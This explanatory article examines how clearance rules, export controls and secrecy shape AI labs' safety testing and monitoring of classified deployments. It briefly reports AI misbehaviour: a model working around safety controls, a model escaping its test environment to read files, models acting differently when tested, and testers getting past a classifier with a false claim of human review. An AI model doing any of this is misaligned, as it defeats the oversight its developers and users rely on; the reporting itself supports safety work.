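A cleared employee who sees something illegal can report it without going to the press. Federal law protects employees of defense contractors who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public in connection with a contract. The people they can report to include members of Congress, managers at the lab who are responsible for investigating such problems, and inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within. If the lab retaliates, the inspector general investigates, the agency can order the lab to reinstate the employee with back pay, and the employee can eventually sue.

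That law does not cover disclosures by intelligence agencies' contractors about the agencies' activities. A separate law protects those contractors' employees, but leaves enforcement to the president instead of the courts. Another prohibits officials from withdrawing a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, but allows appeals only within the executive branch, without review by a judge.

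A cleared worker can take an urgent concern about intelligence work to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency should send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. In 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to report President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. The complaint eventually led to Trump's first impeachment, and in 2020 Trump fired the inspector general. In January 2025 he fired about 17 other inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

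The largest gap concerns legal conduct. An engineer who objects to the Pentagon buying Americans' location data and analyzing it with her model probably has no wrongdoing to report if the practice is lawful. Most objections in the 2026 letters were of this kind, because the signatories feared what the law would allow. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some frontier-lab employees who report catastrophic risks, but it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

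The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would widen protection for AI workers who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers about security flaws and safety failures. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Grassley's office argues that AI companies' nondisclosure and severance agreements discourage people from speaking up. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill.

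The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Even if it passed, it would probably do little for someone who objects to a lawful military use.

### Objecting from inside

Supporters of classified work can reply that a cleared employee makes a better critic than an uncleared one because she knows what the customer does and doesn't have to rely on rumors. She can also raise a problem with the officers who use the model and with cleared executives at her own company. OpenAI makes a version of this argument. It says its limits are more enforceable than those in earlier agreements partly because it keeps "cleared OpenAI personnel in the loop."

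The argument for dissenting internally is strongest when the objection is about reliability. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* reports that Altman told staff the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise about how its technology can be applied, but did not want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. An engineer who shows that a model confuses ambulances with army trucks might therefore prevent a disaster that a petition could not, but her expertise gives her no say in whether the operation itself is right.

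Oppenheimer knew the subject and had an official channel for his advice. He gave that advice in secret to the body that had asked for it, and his opponents later used it against him. Most advisers who disagree with a weapons program are not treated this way, but they can see from his case that following the rules does not guarantee their safety.

Secrecy can also hurt a lab that is behaving well. Suppose uncleared staff believe that the Pentagon is using their model to choose targets, and a cleared colleague knows that it only schedules truck repairs. If the use is classified, she cannot correct them, and the lab may lose researchers over a false belief.

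## What the rules do to safety teams

A lab's safety team tests a model for dangerous abilities and behavior before release, then monitors its use. Most of this work involves only the lab's own unclassified models, so foreign nationals can do it. However, they may have to stay out of some weapons-related tests, and they cannot inspect a model on a classified network or read the results of a classified government test.

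### The team's tasks

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. The *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with them, covers most of what a safety team does. Before release, Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone build chemical or biological weapons, break into computers or speed up AI research. It also ran alignment tests, which look for behavior such as lying to users or evading oversight.

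Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic checked, the model had worked around a safety control to finish a user's task. An outside tester reported that the model had also exploited a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

The table applies the clearance and export rules to these tasks. Individual projects may differ.

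| Task | Classified information | Export-controlled technology |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research on a commercial model | Not needed | Unlikely |
| Chemical and biological weapons tests | Not needed for the lab's own tests | Likely in some answers |
| Nuclear weapons tests | Needed to judge the most dangerous answers | Likely in some answers |
| Cyber tests | Needed only for the government's benchmark | Possible |
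| Monitoring and incident review, commercial use | Not needed | Possible in flagged conversations |
| Monitoring and incident review, classified network | Needed | Depends on the customer's work |

The rules affect commercial monitoring less obviously than weapons testing, but a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation about nerve agents reads the same answer the user received. If that answer is controlled, the lab may have released it to the reviewer as well as the user.

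### Weapons tests and foreign staff

Evaluators try to get the most dangerous answer a model can give. Anthropic's testers use versions of Claude without the usual safeguards, give them search tools, and rewrite prompts that fail. If the model can produce dangerous information, a good test will show it to the evaluator. Just Security points out that a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber evaluation could therefore release controlled information to whoever runs it.

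The ITAR cover nerve agents and some modified biological agents, while the EAR cover technology for producing many dangerous pathogens. The EAR also restrict some technology for hacking tools, with exemptions for people who report or fix vulnerabilities. Many of a model's answers will only repeat published science, but the lab cannot be sure of that before the test.

Chinese nationals are the most likely to be left out of weapons tests, because State Department policy is to refuse them ITAR licenses. This is an inference from the rules, as no lab is publicly known to have barred them. A lab could still keep them on alignment research and most other safety work.

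Losing even a few specialists could matter because labs increasingly depend on human judgment for these tests. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that its automated tests could no longer rule out the most serious level of biological risk. It relied mainly on trials with human participants and on red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harm.

The expert panels are small. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them. Two rated the help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it zero. Leaving out any one of them would have changed the overall result considerably.

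A less expert replacement could also get the answer wrong in either direction. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its mistakes, which included invented doses and tenfold errors of scale. Someone who misses such mistakes may think a useless plan is dangerous. A weak tester may also miss a real danger, since science fellows at the company needed their own expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful information. Anthropic has not published its testers' citizenship.

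### Nuclear tests with the Energy Department

It is harder for a lab to test whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon than a biological one, because information about nuclear weapon design is secret by law no matter who produces it. A biologist can check a model's advice about growing a virus without a clearance, but a physicist without one may not be able to tell whether a bomb design would work, and she cannot lawfully read the documents that would settle the question.

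Anthropic leaves nuclear-risk testing of its models to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, which it has worked with since 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

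Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two sides then built a classifier to spot dangerous conversations:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year in a secure environment.
2. They wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to receive it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. The company used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of invented ones, some dangerous and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
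5. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the test.

The invented prompts let NNSA check the classifier without revealing secrets, and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic has not said whether foreign nationals on its staff could see the list of warning signs.

In the test, the classifier labeled 96.2 percent of prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been dangerous, whereas real users rarely send dangerous prompts. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms among 80 would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4 percent.

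The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic used it on real conversations, flagging discussions of news from the Middle East. The company recognized these as harmless after summarizing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is good evidence that it works on the kind of prompt its designers expected.

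Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, doubts that the classifier is needed. She argues that it is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, according to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*. One reply is that a capable model might combine public facts into something secret. NNSA is in the best position to know whether Claude can do this, but Anthropic does not publish the test results.

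NNSA gives even Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance" to protect nuclear secrets. Anthropic's researchers may learn that a model gave a worrying answer, but not what the answer was. They can add a filter, but would struggle to trace the problem to something in the training data.

The arrangement also depends on a single agency, NNSA, which no private firm could lawfully replace, although a lab can replace an outside biology consultant. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that President Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology could affect this work. Anthropic's February system card had a section on nuclear risk, but the September card does not. The tests may have stopped, or the company may have stopped describing them.

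### Cleared researchers in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

Once a model runs on a classified network, only cleared staff can see what it does there. In its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI promised to have "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." The company also runs the safety software around the model, including classifiers it can update. It argues that this lets it check independently that the Pentagon respects its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

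"In the loop" could describe a researcher who reads flagged conversations every day or one the engineers consult twice a year. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many researchers are involved, which records they can read, or whether they can stop a use they think breaks the agreement. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon violates the terms, but executives would make that decision.

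The researchers may have more influence through the classifiers. If they help decide what the software blocks, they can stop a whole category of requests without asking permission each time. They probably cannot stop a lawful operation just because they think it is unwise, since Sam Altman has told staff that they do not get to weigh in on such decisions.

A classifier can also analyze only what passes through the model. It could flag a request to track a named American, but it could less easily determine whether a list of phone numbers belongs to Americans, or whether an officer will review a proposed target before a strike. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the customer, who need not answer unless the contract requires it.

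The terms raised doubts from the start. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. When OpenAI took Anthropic's place, it was unclear whether the Pentagon still insisted on collecting such data. Three days later, OpenAI announced new language that bars "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon could still argue that information about Americans in a foreign intelligence file was there by accident.

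OpenAI's contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says today's rules will still apply under the contract even if the government later relaxes them. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which its cloud-only agreement does not allow. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link but less so for a weapon that stays connected to a network.

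### Who reviews incidents on isolated networks

A lab's usual monitoring tools cannot reach a model on an air-gapped network, such as the one at Los Alamos, unless the customer installs a copy there. People with security clearances must then read whatever the tools flag.

Suppose a model on such a network gives a million answers a month and misbehaves in 0.01 percent of them, the upper limit of what Anthropic found inside the company. One or two cleared researchers could investigate the resulting 100 incidents if each took two hours, but someone would first have to find them by running a monitor over all million answers and correcting it when it flags the wrong ones. Without a monitor, the lab would depend on users to report problems, and analysts are unlikely to report false answers they believed.

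The industrial security rule requires a cleared company to report to the government any loss or compromise of classified information. A model that ignores instructions or misleads its user has not necessarily leaked anything, so that requirement may not apply. The contract would then determine who is responsible for such an incident, and no lab is known to have publicly described how it divides the work with its classified customers.

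Cleared staff can rebuild an incident with invented material so that uncleared colleagues can study it. This works best for a simple fault, such as a misread table. It is less reliable for deception, because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. If the invented case fails to reproduce the behavior, the uncleared researchers cannot tell whether the model is safe or the case was unconvincing.

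### Tests by the Commerce Department's AI center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI already had them. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and labs often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

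Government testers have found problems that the labs missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the testers got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, a flaw Anthropic then fixed. The British institute in the title, now called the AI Security Institute, is a foreign government body, so this benefit did not depend on excluding foreigners. The institute also tested Claude Opus 5's cyber abilities, according to Anthropic's July 2026 system card.

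It is harder to learn what CAISI's national security tests find. CAISI and other US agencies spent a week testing whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help biology experts "in a national security context." Anthropic's February system card describes the exercise but gives no result.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping an expert in charge. White House officials pushed out its director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Few people understand these models, and a government that distrusts former lab employees will have even fewer to choose from.

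### The classified cyber benchmark

President Trump's June 2, 2026 executive order on AI security gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a separate, classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to R&D World (2026). The system is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

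There are good reasons to keep such a test secret, since attackers could learn from a public one which techniques work, and labs could train their models to pass it. But secrecy also hides mistakes in the test. Anthropic, for example, uses a test from the biosecurity organization SecureBio to check whether a model can evade DNA-screening systems. Anthropic has warned that this test may reject some valid designs and accept others that would not produce a working virus. Outsiders can account for those errors because the company published the warning, but they could not account for a fault in the cyber benchmark.

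The officials who run the benchmark can read its results, as can lab employees with the right clearance and an agency's approval. Uncleared employees can't read them, and neither can outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, unless some of their staff obtain clearances and access. A lab could therefore learn that its model is "covered" while most of its safety team never finds out which tasks the model completed.

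The NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for records about the government's testing framework, and Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported in September that the government had released 132 pages, which he thought revealed very little. One result became public when an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems within hours during a test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026).

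Officials may also move more testing to places that exclude foreign experts. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* names the three nuclear weapons laboratories as possible sites for classified evaluations, and Chinese citizens need a waiver to work there. OpenAI has argued for keeping evaluations in a civilian agency, which would make it easier to include people without clearances.

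### A safety team of 20

Suppose a lab's safety team has 20 members: ten US citizens, three green-card holders and seven people on work visas, two of them Chinese. Three of the citizens hold Top Secret clearances, and two of these also have access to the program in which a government customer uses the lab's model.

The table shows how many people could do each task. The weapons evaluation may produce ITAR-controlled answers, and the example assumes that the five non-Chinese visa holders could get licenses.

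| Task | Can do it now | Could join with a license | Cannot do it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the public model | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the weapons evaluation | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Read classified benchmark results | 3 at most | 0 | At least 17 |
| Inspect the classified deployment | 2 | 0 | 18 |

The weapons evaluation loses few people permanently, though the lab would need a separate license for each of the five. An order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026 would leave only 13 people to do even ordinary testing of the affected model. The classified deployment has only two inspectors. If they disagree about an incident, they cannot show it to the other 18.

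The choice of inspectors matters as much as their number. Suppose five of the 20 know how to detect a model that is hiding its abilities. If the lab picked its two inspectors at random, there would be a 55 percent chance that neither had this skill. If skill and citizenship are unrelated, a lab that plans ahead could nearly always nominate a specialist for a clearance, because the chance that none of the five is a citizen is less than 2 percent.

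A safety specialist might not want a clearance. If a lab signs a contract before choosing a specialist, it may have to start with employees who already hold clearances. These employees are more likely to come from security or government work than from alignment research.

### Weighing the effects

The best-documented benefit of working with cleared experts is knowledge that a lab could not get elsewhere. For example, one lab built a working classifier from NNSA's warning signs. Cleared staff may also receive intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse a model, but no public example shows how such a warning changed a lab's safety work.

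Restricting access to a model without safeguards can also protect its weights, because fewer people could copy them. Theft of this version would be especially dangerous, since a thief could use it for weapons work without getting around refusals. A lab gets this protection by limiting access to those who need it, regardless of citizenship. Admitting only citizens may protect the weights further, but this is an inference, and the espionage cases do not show how large the effect is.

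The June export order and the secrecy of government test results are documented, but their effect on safety is less certain. The order covered foreign persons everywhere, so Britain's AI Security Institute would presumably have needed a license too. Nobody has shown that the interruption caused anyone to miss a danger.

Outside groups still check unclassified models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the research group MCNAIR, examined Anthropic's biological and chemical risk assessment for the model and called for more human trials and independent risk assessments. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with OpenAI's and Google's to judge how far outsiders could verify them. Neither group needed a clearance because the companies had published their methods and scores,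 but the groups could not have done the same for a classified deployment.

At worst, a small cleared team could miss a danger that a larger one would have caught. This remains an inference, as no such case is public. But if it happened on a classified network, the people best able to recognize it might never see the evidence.
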